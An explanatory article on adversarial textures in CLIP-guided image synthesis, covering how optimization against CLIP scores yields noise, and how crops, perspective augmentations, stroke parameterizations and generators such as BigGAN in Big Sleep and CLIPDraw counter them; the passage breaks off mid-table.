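# Adversarial textures in CLIP-guided image synthesis, and the augmentations, model averaging and generator priors used against them

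## How an image is optimized against CLIP, and what an adversarial texture is

CLIP-guided image synthesis makes pictures from text without training a network to draw them. A program starts from an image, often random noise, and uses CLIP, a model OpenAI released in January 2021, to score how well the image fits a caption. It then changes the image slightly to raise the score, and repeats this hundreds of times. Programmers and artists made many pictures this way in 2021 and 2022, before models trained to generate images from text became common.

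CLIP can give a high score to an image that people would judge a poor match for the prompt. Without countermeasures, the optimization tends to produce colored noise or scattered fragments of objects that score higher than a good photograph would. These patterns are called adversarial textures. Much of the work of the period went into avoiding them by randomly altering the image before each scoring, averaging several CLIP models, or restricting the search to images that a pretrained generator can produce.

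### What CLIP measures

CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the pair on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. At each training step, the program compared every image in a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs with every text in the batch. This made about a billion comparisons, only 32,768 of which were between an image and its own text. The program then adjusted both networks to make the vectors of true pairs more similar and those of false pairs less similar. OpenAI's announcement page, *CLIP*, describes the task as picking out the text that came with a given image from 32,768 candidates.

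The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an image x with vector f(x) and a text t with vector g(t), the CLIP score is

s(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

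Even images that match their text well score far below 1. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) scored ten famous paintings against their titles with one of the larger CLIP models. Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title, and between 0.03 and 0.20 with the other nine. An image of random noise scored 0.12 to 0.18. The gap between random noise and an excellent match is therefore about 0.15, so a gain of 0.1 is large.

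Freiberger and colleagues attribute the low ceiling to a "modality gap", a lasting misalignment between image vectors and text vectors. The training objective also didn't require higher scores, because it multiplies every score by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, before comparing the candidates. At the cap, a lead of 0.1 over a rival text multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, roughly 22,000. The true caption therefore needed only a small lead, and only on images from the internet. Training didn't constrain the scores of images that nobody would post, so an optimizer is free to move toward them.

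### The loop

Before the loop starts, the program computes the text's vector once. CLIP's own weights stay fixed throughout. Each pass then runs as follows.

1. **Render.** The program turns its current parameters, θ, into an image. In the simplest case the parameters are the pixels themselves and there is nothing to do. They may also be the positions and colors of brush strokes, or a latent code, the vector or grid of vectors that an image generator turns into a picture. The choice of what to adjust is the parameterization.
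2. **Encode.** The program resizes the image to CLIP's input size and runs the image network on it, which gives the image's vector, u.
3. **Compare.** It computes the score s between u and the text's vector.
4. **Send the gradient back.** It works out, for every parameter, how much the score would change if that parameter moved a little. Write v and û for the text vector and the image vector scaled to length 1. The derivative of the score with respect to u is then (v − s û) / ‖u‖, which is the text vector less the part of it that the image vector already shares. Backpropagation, the standard use of the chain rule in neural networks, carries this signal back through CLIP to the pixels, and through the renderer to θ.
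5. **Change the image.** It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that raises the score.
6. **Repeat.** Freiberger and colleagues, working on bare pixels from a random start, ran 1,000 passes.

When the parameters are a latent code ξ for a generator G, the procedure is to maximize the score s(G(ξ), t) over ξ, and *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) writes it in roughly this form. The optimization uses no example picture of the thing described. Features of the final image that do not affect the score depend on the starting point and the parameterization, and nothing in the formula favors an image that a person would recognize.

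Programmers intervened most often between the first two steps. An augmentation is a random change to the image (a shift, a tilt, some added noise) made before CLIP scores it, and a view is one such altered copy. Big Sleep, the first widely used notebook to search inside an image generator, took random crops at this point for CLIP to score.

### Adversarial examples, fooling images and adversarial textures

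The term "adversarial" comes from research on image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) define an adversarial example as an input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. They altered an image by about the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record, and GoogLeNet, a classifier, assigned it to a different class. They found the change by taking the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels, which is step 4 of the loop applied to a different quantity. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that pushing a gray image toward a text is nearly the same problem as an adversarial attack of limited size, and that with ordinary encoders the result is an image nobody can interpret.

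In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) didn't start from a photograph. They randomly mutated images and kept the ones a classifier rated highest. For 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, mutating raw pixels produced static that the classifier assigned to the class with at least 99% confidence. When they used an encoding that favors regular patterns, the median confidence over all classes was 88%, and people still could not recognize the objects. They called the results "fooling images".

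An adversarial texture is a pattern, produced by optimization, that raises the CLIP score but does not look to people like what the text describes. It is usually closer to a fooling image than to an adversarial example, because most CLIP art started from noise rather than from an existing photograph. The word "texture" fits because such patterns often repeat. Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements from their images and found that in many cases the classifier's confidence fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. They concluded that the networks had learned local features better than the overall structure of objects. Their classifier was not CLIP, but the same tendency would explain a CLIP-guided image that contains several beaks but no whole bird.

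The definition depends on what people see, so it matters whether they already know the label. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that once a viewer knows the label, the image often starts to make sense. For example, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of the sea. A fair test therefore uses a viewer who has not read the caption. More generally, the test needs a held-out judge, meaning a person or model whose rating the optimizer did not use.

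An ugly image can pass that test. If the program paints a dog with five legs and a smeared face, and the stranger says "dog", the picture is bad but its score reflects what it shows. An image can also score well for a reason any viewer can see without depicting the subject, most simply by spelling out the prompt. Some drawings by the stroke-based program CLIPDraw do this. CLIP's vectors carry a good deal of information about writing. When Radford and colleagues turned sentences from a sentiment test into images, a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors sorted them with 80.5% accuracy. Writing also needs a different remedy from fine noise, because a small shift or crop that would spoil the noise leaves large letters readable.

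### Why a high score is cheap

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the first versions OpenAI released, takes an image of that size and returns a vector of 512 numbers. To a first approximation, the pixels of any image can therefore be changed in at least 150,016 independent directions without changing the vector. An enormous number of images have nearly the same score, and very few of them show anything recognizable.

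The CLIP score is easy to raise for a related reason, which Goodfellow and colleagues worked out for a linear model. If each of n inputs changes by ε in the direction that raises the output, and the output's slope has average magnitude m per input, the output grows by ε × m × n. When n is large, the output can grow a lot even if ε is too small to see.

Put in numbers for CLIP. Suppose that the score's slope is 0.0002 per value on average, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. This slope is assumed for the sake of the illustration; it is not a measurement. Moving every value by 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary image file, adds

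0.0002 × 150,528 × 1/255 ≈ 0.118

Well-matched image-text pairs score only around 0.3, and noise scores around 0.15. A single directed step, too small to see, would cover most of that difference. Moving each value by the same amount in a random direction would barely change the score, because the gains and losses mostly cancel. The net change grows only with the square root of n, which is about 388, and is typically near 0.0003. Grain in a photograph therefore has little effect on the score.

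A real network is not linear, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports marked non-linearity even within small changes to an image, and more of it along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The optimizer does not need a constant slope, though, because it recomputes the slope on every pass. Measurements are also consistent with the arithmetic. In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), attacks that changed no pixel value by more than 1/255 cut CLIP's classification accuracy to 0.09%.

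An attacker does not need the gradient. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, started from a white canvas, proposed random changes to one value at a time, and kept a change only if it raised the score from CLIP ViT-B/16. After 50,000 proposals they had altered about 0.3% of the values (some 440). The nearly blank images averaged 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the white canvas and 0.27 for real photographs of the classes. When they gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of its class, the score often dropped before it recovered, so the specks were not a faint version of the photograph. With full access to the gradient, Freiberger and colleagues optimized one unrecognizable image against all ten painting titles at once. It scored 0.54 or 0.55 on every title, well above what any of the paintings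 scored for its own.

Gupta and colleagues found that their images were sensitive to transformations and specific to the model they had attacked. If that holds for adversarial textures in general, random alterations to the image and a second CLIP model should break many of them.

### What feature visualization had already worked out

People who had optimized images to find out what classifiers respond to already knew all of this in 2021. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and adjusted it toward what a classifier would label a banana. This worked poorly until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlation between neighboring pixels. According to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), the company released the code as DeepDream, and a small art movement grew up around it.

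Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out what researchers had learned since. Unconstrained optimization gives high-frequency noise, which they connect with adversarial examples. They do not claim to understand it fully, but they trace part of it to layers that skip or pool pixels, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They sort the remedies into three families:

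- *Penalties on high frequencies.* The program penalizes differences between neighboring pixels, or blurs the image at every step. Blurring suppresses noise and also suppresses real edges.
- *Robustness to transformations.* The program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns which survive the change keep their score. Even small movements help a good deal.
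- *Learned priors.* The program searches among the outputs of a generator trained on real images. This gives the most realistic pictures, at a price: one can no longer tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

That last drawback is serious for a researcher, but an artist who wants a picture of a lighthouse can mostly ignore it, which may be why people adopted generators so quickly for use with CLIP. Olah and colleagues separately discuss optimizing an image's frequency components instead of its pixels. This changes which solutions the search reaches easily, but not which images score best.

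The three families do not include averaging several models, and the earlier evidence on it was discouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that averaging does little to reduce vulnerability, since one adversarial example often fools several networks. Nguyen and colleagues found some images that fooled two networks and others that fooled only the network they had evolved against. These difficulties remained when CLIP changed the objective from a neuron or one of a thousand classes to any sentence a user typed.

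### Chronology, 2021 to 2022

- **5 January 2021.** OpenAI announced CLIP together with DALL·E, a model trained to generate images from text. It published code and weights for CLIP and held DALL·E back. By the account in ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, it took a day for people to start steering image generators with CLIP.
- **January 2021.** Ryan Murdock released Big Sleep, which joined CLIP to the generator BigGAN.
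- **Early April 2021.** Murdock and Katherine Crowson began to pair CLIP with VQGAN, a generator that researchers in Heidelberg had described the previous December.
- **Mid-2021.** CLIPDraw appeared in June. By then, as Elliott (2022), in *CLIP Art and The New Aesthetics of AI*, recounts, programmers were attaching CLIP to a whole range of generators, each with its own look.
- **December 2021.** Liu and colleagues published FuseDream, and OpenAI published GLIDE, a diffusion model trained on captioned images.
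- **April 2022.** OpenAI announced DALL·E 2.
- **August 2022.** Stable Diffusion came out with public weights. It uses CLIP's text network to encode the caption, and it produces an image without optimizing anything against a CLIP score.

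## Big Sleep: searching inside an image generator and scoring random crops

Big Sleep, a notebook Ryan Murdock released in January 2021, turned a prompt into a picture by adjusting the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on photographs, until CLIP gave the output a high score. It combined two countermeasures against adversarial textures, using the generator to keep the search away from most noise images and scoring 128 random crops of each picture instead of the whole picture. Many later notebooks replaced BigGAN with another generator and kept the crops.

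### From Deep Daze to Big Sleep

Murdock, who posts as Advadnoun and was then at the University of Utah, had already written a program called Deep Daze. It used no pretrained generator. Its parameterization was a SIREN, a small neural network that represents a single picture. The network takes the position of a pixel and returns that pixel's color, and each layer computes

z′ = sin(ω(Wz + b))

where z is the previous layer's output, W and b are the layer's weights, and ω sets how quickly the sine wave oscillates. The optimizer changes W and b until the picture scores well. Each weight affects the whole picture, so the optimizer cannot set pixels one at a time. But a SIREN starts with random weights and has learned nothing from photographs, so it has no preference for recognizable objects over abstract patterns.

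D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, returned to this idea with a relative of SIREN whose early layers hold coarse shapes and later layers hold fine detail. Optimizing the layers in that order suppressed high-frequency artifacts, and they got recognizable pictures from one unmodified CLIP model. But they also started each search from a network fitted to a blurred photograph with a similar caption, and pulled the result toward CLIP's vectors for real images, so their success is only weak evidence of what a bare SIREN can do.

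Gradient descent works more easily in a latent space where most points already give a realistic image, according to a reply in the fast.ai forum thread *Attempting to generate images using nothing but CLIP*. Murdock was searching such a space within a couple of weeks of CLIP's release, according to ML Berkeley, and named the result after both DeepDream and the film noir *The Big Sleep*. A programmer known as lucidrains soon packaged it as a one-line command, in a repository that the software index Ecosyste.ms dates to 18 January 2021.

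### BigGAN's two inputs

BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, one network (the generator) produces images while a second (the discriminator) learns to tell them from real ones, and each trains against the other. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained BigGAN on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The generator takes two inputs:

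- *The noise vector.* In the version used with CLIP this is 128 numbers, which during training came at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It settles matters such as the pose of a flower or a dog.
- *The class vector.* This has 1,000 entries, one per class. During training, one entry was 1 and all the others were 0. The generator converts it into a shorter vector, the class embedding, which adjusts the strength of the signals in every layer.

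The noise and class vectors together contain 1,128 numbers, compared with 786,432 in a 512 by 512 pixel picture with three color channels. Big Sleep loosened this restriction somewhat by feeding different noise and class vectors to different layers, but it still adjusted far fewer numbers than the picture contains.

The effect on the search follows from the chain rule. Let g be the gradient of the CLIP score with respect to the pixels, and let J be the matrix that records how much each pixel value changes when each input changes. The gradient with respect to the inputs is Jᵀg. A step of size η along it changes the picture by about

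η J Jᵀ g

A search over bare pixels would move the picture along g. Here the picture can move only along combinations of the columns of J, which are changes the generator can make, such as turning a head or replacing grass with soil. The invisible grain that so easily raises a CLIP score requires every pixel value to move in its own best direction, but the generator moves them together.

BigGAN's training, which pushed its outputs toward photographs, matters more than its small number of inputs, since a generator with 1,128 inputs could still produce nothing but static. The drawback is that the pictures look like ImageNet. In *Generative Search Engines* (2021), Colton, Smith and colleagues, including Murdock, found that a random starting point usually gave a dog or a bird, and that many finished pictures still looked like one. They then started drawing 20 random starting points and keeping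 the one closest to the prompt and furthest from the words "dog" and "bird". ImageNet contains many dogs, and Brock and colleagues note that dogs are distinguished mostly by texture, which makes them easier for BigGAN than crowds, whose large-scale structure it handles badly.

BigGAN can nevertheless draw much more than its 1,000 classes. In *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, Li, Mai and colleagues (2019) kept the generator fixed and optimized only the class embedding, using an image classifier where later work would use CLIP. They tried 50 kinds of scene from another dataset. For "hotel room", which is not an ImageNet class, the nearest class, "quilt", gave beds with blankets, while the optimized embedding gave bedrooms with lamps and windows. Across the 50 scenes, a classifier of the type used in the search recognized 49% of the images, compared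 with 17% for the nearest ImageNet classes. The search had optimized that kind of score directly, so a better sign is that the images also came closer to real photographs on FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images (41 against 53, where lower is better).

### How the search leaves the generator's range

The generator reliably produces something like a photograph only when its inputs resemble those used in training. Brock and colleagues found that even a small change to the inputs can cause it to fail. They resampled the largest values in the noise vector so that all its entries fell closer to zero. This usually improves individual pictures, but some of their larger models produced saturated artifacts instead. Only 16% of the models tolerated the change, compared with 60% when training included a penalty meant to make the generator smoother.

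The class input is even more fragile. Li and colleagues added random noise to the class embeddings. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 had almost no effect, but at 0.3 both quality and variety got worse, and pictures of daisies gradually became unrecognizable as the noise increased. Even without added noise, the class "window screen" produced noisy patterns that people could not identify. So BigGAN can produce noisy images, and an optimizer may find the inputs that produce them if they improve its score.

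According to the README of the packaged version, Big Sleep "often steers off the manifold into noise" because of the class input. (The manifold is the set of realistic images within the space of all images.) This explanation is plausible because the generator was trained on noise vectors from a continuous range of values, but on only 1,000 class vectors. An optimizer that moves the class vector in small steps spends nearly all its time on values between those 1,000, which weren't used in training.

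Murdock's code penalizes this drift in two ways. Weights & Biases' *Image Generation Based on Abstract Concepts Using CLIP + BigGAN* reproduces the penalties with comments. One penalty rises as the mean, spread, skewness and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) of a noise vector's entries move away from those of a normal distribution. The other multiplies every class weight except the largest by 50, squares the results, and averages them. The program adds both penalties to −100 times the average CLIP score and minimizes the total.

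The class penalty is small when only a few classes are mixed. A second class with a weight of 0.5 adds a penalty of (50 × 0.5)² / 999 ≈ 0.63, which a rise of 0.006 in the CLIP score offsets. Giving all 999 other classes that weight would add 625, far more than any CLIP score could offset. The optimizer can therefore blend a few classes with little penalty, but not all of them at once. Such blending is presumably how Big Sleep drew things that ImageNet lacks.

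Katherine Crowson, writing as RiversHaveWings (2022), later concluded that the length of the class vector matters most. In training, that length was always 1. She drew the 1,000 weights from a normal distribution and divided them by √1000, which keeps the length near 1. BigGAN had never received negative weights in training, but they did little harm. When she instead set up the weights as Big Sleep does, with each between 0 and 1, the search got stuck on dogs. Her results suggest that a class vector can be far from anything in training and still give good pictures if its length is right. Her fix might not carry over unchanged to Big Sleep, because she was sampling many pictures for a prompt rather than optimizing toward a single best one.

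The README describes two remedies. Users can cap the number of classes the search may use, for instance at 15, which makes the search more stable but narrows the range of pictures. They can also have the program keep the picture with the highest CLIP score so far, in case the search later produces noise.

That second remedy relies on the same score that the search exploits. It works when drifting into noise lowers the score, which does happen. Colton and colleagues observed that the score in a typical run either levels off or plummets below zero. Keeping an earlier picture then loses nothing. But if the search has found noise that CLIP rates above a good picture, the program will save the noise and discard the picture, an error that a judge not used in the search could catch.

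For at least some subjects, the score stayed informative inside BigGAN. Judging their own pictures of architecture, Colton and colleagues report that those with an average score of 0.29 or more were almost always detailed and true to the prompt. About 80% were also coherent on close inspection. In the rest, the buildings were too confused to use, even though the pictures met the same score threshold.

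They were less happy with other subjects. When they ran 25 searches for each of a range of imaginative prompts, they considered only about 5% of the results good enough to show anyone. The rate was 25% for "A church in a desert" and 0% for "A palace with no windows". Prompts that asked for a famous painter's style did better, at around 20%, partly because people accept jumbled images in a style like Picasso's. A professional tattoo artist also reviewed 2,000 pictures for them in batches of 25. The artist immediately rejected ten per batch, mostly for not matching the prompt, and found 3.4 per batch useful as inspiration. The artist knew the prompts, which makes this an easier test than asking a stranger what a picture shows.

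### Searching without a gradient

Galatolo, Cimino and Vaglini (2021), in *Generating images from caption and vice versa via CLIP-Guided Generative Latent Space*, combined CLIP with BigGAN within weeks of Murdock, but searched with a genetic algorithm, which doesn't compute gradients. The algorithm keeps a population of latent codes, scores the image each one produces, and creates the next generation by combining and randomly altering the better ones. It ran for 500 generations, which took five to ten minutes per prompt.

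Their encoding prevented some of the drift described above by making each of the 1,000 classes either on or off, with no fractional weights, and keeping the 128 noise values between −2 and 2. Besides a high CLIP score, their algorithm optimized for images that the GAN's own discriminator classified as real, an objective Big Sleep lacked.

They could not use the discriminator with BigGAN, because only the generator was public. They tested it on StyleGAN2, which has separate versions for faces, cars and churches, and judged by eye that it improved the pictures. Without it, the search was freer to raise the CLIP score in odd ways. Given the prompt of a blonde girl with glasses, the church generator produced two windows that looked something like a face with glasses. Given "a blue car in the snow", the face generator produced a man in the snow in a blue sweater. These images are not noise, and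 a viewer can work out why CLIP scored them highly. The search can only use what the generator can produce, so it takes whatever comes closest to the prompt.

Galatolo and colleagues used no discriminator with BigGAN, and rated their pictures for three captions high for relevance and medium for quality. Colton and colleagues mention unpublished trials by other notebook authors in which evolutionary search took up to three times as long as gradient search and gave much worse pictures. The restricted inputs probably did more to keep noise out than the lack of a gradient. Gupta and colleagues, as described earlier, got high scores from nearly blank images by random trial and error on pixels, which also uses no gradient.

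Galatolo and colleagues gave CLIP the whole picture rather than crops. When Colton and colleagues tried that in Big Sleep to save time, they found that it "doesn't work", so the generator alone was evidently not enough to protect a gradient search.

### What the crop code does

Notebook writers in 2021 called these random crops "cutouts". In research on training classifiers, the word means nearly the reverse, blanking out a random square of an image and keeping the rest. Some later notebooks used both operations, with the blanking named "random erasing".

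Sloan (2021), in *The cutouts*, prints the version of the code that kept turning up in one notebook after another. On every pass it does the following for each crop:

1. **Choose a size.** It draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and sets the side of the square to U^p × (max − min) + min, rounded down. Here max is the shorter side of the picture, min is CLIP's input size (usually 224 pixels), and p is a setting named cut_pow.
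2. **Choose a position.** It picks the horizontal and vertical offsets at random, with every position that keeps the square inside the picture equally likely.
3. **Cut.** It copies out that square.
4. **Resize.** It shrinks the square to CLIP's input size by averaging neighboring pixels.

The program then stacks the crops into one batch. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the program compares every vector with the prompt and averages the results. Most notebooks used 32 to 40 crops per pass, a number Sloan attributes mainly to the graphics card's memory.

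For a picture 448 pixels wide and high, the side runs from 224 up to nearly 448. The average of U^p is 1/(p + 1), so the mean side is

224 + 224/(p + 1)

| cut_pow | Mean side (pixels) | Crops wider than 336 pixels | Average share of the picture in a crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 373 | 75% | 71% |
| 1 | 336 | 50% | 58% |
| 2 | 299 | 29% | 47% |

A high cut_pow thus gives CLIP more close-ups, and a low one gives it more nearly complete views.

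Murdock's original rule instead drew each crop's side length from a normal distribution centered on 0.8 of the picture's width, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and moved any value outside the range from 0.5 to 0.95 to the nearer limit. As a result, about 31% of the crops have the largest size and 16% the smallest.

Both versions sample the middle of the picture more often than the edges. A 336-pixel crop of the 448-pixel picture can start at any of 113 positions across and 113 down, which makes 12,769 placements. All of them contain the center, but only one contains a given corner pixel. With cut_pow at 1, and counting crops of every size, a corner pixel appears in about one crop in 350. At 32 crops per pass, the optimizer gets a signal about that pixel roughly once in eleven passes, while nearly every crop includes the center.

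Artists did not necessarily want to get rid of this, because it tends to put the subject in the middle. It was a nuisance in wide panoramas, where the ends got little coverage. One notebook developer who evened out the coverage in late 2021 got panoramas that were less repetitive but had weaker compositions.

### Two accounts of why crops help

Sloan could not tell from the code what the crops were for, but found an answer in a tweet by the artist Mario Klingemann. Klingemann explained that CLIP accepts only a small square image, so notebooks feed it random crops at several scales to let it work on the whole image and its details together. On this account, the crops compensate for CLIP's low input resolution. Shrinking a 512-pixel picture to 224 pixels merges about five pixels into one, and CLIP can give no useful guidance on detail lost this way.

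The other account treats the crops as a defense. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) states the principle for augmentations in general: if an image matches a prompt, randomly altered copies of it should match too. The procedure is to maximize

cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) + Reg(x)

where x is the image, p the prompt, V and T are CLIP's two networks, A is a random alteration drawn afresh at each step, and Reg stands for any further penalties. A lighthouse is still a lighthouse when it moves forty pixels to the left or grows by a third. An adversarial texture often depends on the exact way its pixels line up with CLIP's input grid. A crop shifts that alignment, and the resizing changes the pattern itself. For example, grain that alternates from one pixel to the next passes unchanged through a 224-pixel crop, but the averaging wipes it out in a crop twice as wide.

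The two accounts are compatible, but they predict different results for a program that scores only the whole picture. The program should produce a soft but recognizable image if crops only supply detail, and fail outright if they are a defense. Colton and colleagues reported such a failure, which favors the defense account, although they describe it in a single remark and show no pictures of it.

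Sloan compared four pictures made with the same prompt, settings and random seed, but with 30, 20, 10 and 2 crops per pass. Sloan found that the pictures became fuzzier and more "general" as the number fell, as though CLIP were attending to the overall impression and not to particulars, but would not call any of the pictures made with 30, 20 or 10 crops better or worse than the others. Even two crops per pass produced a picture. The program draws new crops on every pass, so a run of 300 passes with two crops each uses 600 different views, and a pattern that works at only one position and size gets little lasting reward. Using more crops per pass makes each step less erratic. The comparison covered only one prompt and one seed, so it can't establish how many crops are enough. FuseDream later studied the averaging more formally.

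Colton and colleagues varied the number of crops on a larger scale, from 32 to 128, using quotations from architects as prompts. They counted a picture as good if it reached a CLIP score of 0.29. The quickest setup that guaranteed at least one good picture in a batch of 25 used 64 crops, and the quickest that guaranteed ten used 100. This is limited evidence for using more crops, because the two setups also differed in step size and in the rule for abandoning a run, and the CLIP score used to judge the pictures was also the quantity being optimized.

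Scoring random crops did not stop the optimizer from writing part of the prompt into the image. Colton and colleagues show a picture for "A galaxy funfair ride" that contains the word "galaxy", and they remark that this is not uncommon.

### Repeated and fragmented subjects

The program compares every crop with the whole prompt. Suppose the prompt is "a lighthouse on a cliff" and the picture has a good lighthouse on the right. A crop from the left shows only sky and sea, so it scores poorly. The gradient from that crop pushes it to match the prompt better, for example by adding a second lighthouse or a piece of one. To score well in every crop, an image must show some of the subject everywhere, but most good photographs have large areas containing nothing the caption mentions.

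The post *malazan clip features* (2021), by a programmer making fantasy pictures without a generator, describes an extreme case. The pictures were 1,024 pixels wide, and the program gave CLIP randomly placed 224-pixel windows, each covering under 5% of the area. This method could fill any amount of space with a pattern of soldiers, mandalas and misspelled book titles, but the programmer wanted CLIP to control "the whole composition, not only little input windows". Randomly shrinking the picture first helped because each window then covered more of it. The programmer next added a blurry view of the whole picture, and could switch it off partway through so that the close-ups could finish the details. The resulting pictures had some overall structure but contained too many swords.

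Big Sleep's crops are much larger, covering from a quarter to 90% of the picture, which should reduce repetition. The bias toward the center also helps. In a 448-pixel picture, every 336-pixel crop contains the whole of a 224-pixel-wide subject in the exact middle, so no such crop pushes the optimizer to add another. If the subject is in the top left quarter instead, only one of the 12,769 possible crop positions contains all of it. By this reasoning, a single central object should come out fairly well, and a scene whose parts belong in different places should come out worse.

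The tests by Weights & Biases fit that pattern. Big Sleep handled colors and moods well but ignored numbers, producing several cup-like objects for both "two cups" and "three cups", and it mostly ignored spatial relations. The crops don't fully explain the miscounting, because CLIP itself is poor at counting. Repetition can also arise without crops. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues repeated their motifs even though the classifier scored each image whole, and a picture with a dozen copies of a cartoon character may well match the character's name better than a picture with one.

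Users could reduce the repetition by lowering cut_pow, which made more of the crops cover most of the picture. But large crops overlap heavily and differ little in scale, so an adversarial texture has to remain effective under fewer variations, and CLIP gets less fine detail to work on. The *malazan* programmer partly avoided this tradeoff by using the prompt "Malazan landscape" for the full frame and "Malazan" for the close-ups, so that the small crops no longer had to look like landscapes.

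## CLIPDraw: strokes in place of pixels, with and without augmentation

*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) describes a program that makes a drawing from a prompt by adjusting up to a few hundred colored strokes until CLIP gives the result a high score. The program has no image generator, so no part of it has learned to produce photographs. Instead, it counters adversarial textures by drawing with strokes, which can't set pixels one at a time, and by having CLIP score only randomly distorted copies of the drawing. When Frans and colleagues removed the distortions, the drawings became unrecognizable.

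### The algorithm

Each stroke is a Bézier curve, a smooth line whose shape depends on a few control points. With four control points, P₀ to P₃, the curve consists of the positions

B(u) = (1 − u)³P₀ + 3(1 − u)²u P₁ + 3(1 − u)u²P₂ + u³P₃

as u runs from 0 to 1. It starts at P₀ and ends at P₃, and the two points between them bend it. CLIPDraw's curves have three to five control points, a thickness, and four color values (red, green, blue and opacity). The program works as follows.

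1. **Encode the prompt.** CLIP turns the text into a vector, once.
2. **Scatter the strokes.** The program places N random curves on a white canvas.
3. **Render.** It turns the curves into pixels.
4. **Distort.** It makes D copies of the picture. Each copy gets a random change of perspective, then a random crop that the program resizes to CLIP's input size.
5. **Score.** It compares every copy with the prompt and adds up the cosines.
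6. **Adjust.** It moves the control points and changes the thicknesses and colors in the direction that raises the total, then returns to step 3. The number of curves stays fixed.

If R(θ) is the rendered picture, t the prompt and A₁ to A_D the distortions drawn on this pass, the program minimizes

L(θ) = −[s(A₁(R(θ)), t) + … + s(A_D(R(θ)), t)]

An ordinary renderer may calculate only whether a stroke covers each pixel. A tiny movement of the stroke then usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. CLIPDraw therefore uses diffvg, a renderer from 2020 that calculates how every pixel's color would change if a stroke moved, widened or changed color. Ajay Jain's VectorAscent had combined CLIP with diffvg earlier in 2021. In the blog post *CLIPDraw*, Frans names the augmentation as the key difference between the two programs.

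The change of perspective, which Big Sleep's crops didn't include, shifts the four corners of the picture by different amounts, as if the viewer saw it from an angle. Straight lines stay straight, but their spacing becomes uneven, so a fine repeating pattern that lines up with CLIP's input grid in one part of the picture no longer does in another. CLIPDraw also uses far fewer copies, 8 per pass in the main comparison, versus 128 crops in Big Sleep. A run of 250 passes still produces 2,000 different views. *FuseDream* later analyzed why averaging over altered copies resists adversarial images. *CLIPDraw++* (2025), a successor, keeps the same two distortions with only 4 copies.

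### How much freedom the strokes remove

A curve with four control points has 13 adjustable numbers: eight coordinates, one thickness and four color values. A drawing of 16 such curves has 208 adjustable numbers and a drawing of 256 has 3,328, compared with 150,528 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

Strokes can't easily produce the invisible grain described earlier. Changing a stroke's color shifts all the pixels under it together, but producing the grain would require making some of them lighter and others darker, so most of the gains and losses cancel. Moving a stroke changes only the pixels along its edges.

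But with 256 strokes, the optimizer can still produce nonsense. CLIP's vector has 512 entries, so by the rough count used for pixels in the first section, at least 2,816 independent changes to the strokes leave the vector unchanged. With 16 strokes, the drawing has fewer adjustable numbers than the vector has entries, so the optimizer can reach only a small part of the space of vectors.

Frans and colleagues use the stroke count to tighten or loosen the restriction. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower", the program drew a few straight lines with 16 strokes. With 32 and 64 strokes, the drawings began to show a square base and triangular scaffolding, and with more they gained background colors and lighting. The restriction weakens as the stroke count rises. Mirowski, Banarse and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP-CLOP*, ran CLIPDraw with 1,000 strokes on "Alan Turing in stained glass" and noticed that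 it combined many strokes into textures. Their own program instead arranges cut-out pictures, such as photographs of animals. The optimizer adjusts only nine numbers per cut-out, which set its color, position and shape, so any fine texture comes from the picture itself.

### Removing one countermeasure at a time

The main comparison ran four methods on the same prompts for 250 steps each. The first was CLIPDraw with 256 strokes and 8 distorted copies of the drawing per step. The second optimized 224 by 224 pixels instead of strokes and kept everything else the same, including the distortions. The third was Murdock's search inside BigGAN, and the fourth was CLIPDraw without distortions.

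CLIPDraw produced drawings that Frans and colleagues could recognize. The pixel version made "interesting textures" but failed to arrange colors and shapes into a picture. BigGAN gave detailed images but failed on prompts far from its training photographs. CLIPDraw without augmentation produced images that scored high but were "nonsense when viewed by humans".

Leaving BigGAN aside, the methods fill three of the four cells in a table:

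| | No augmentation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
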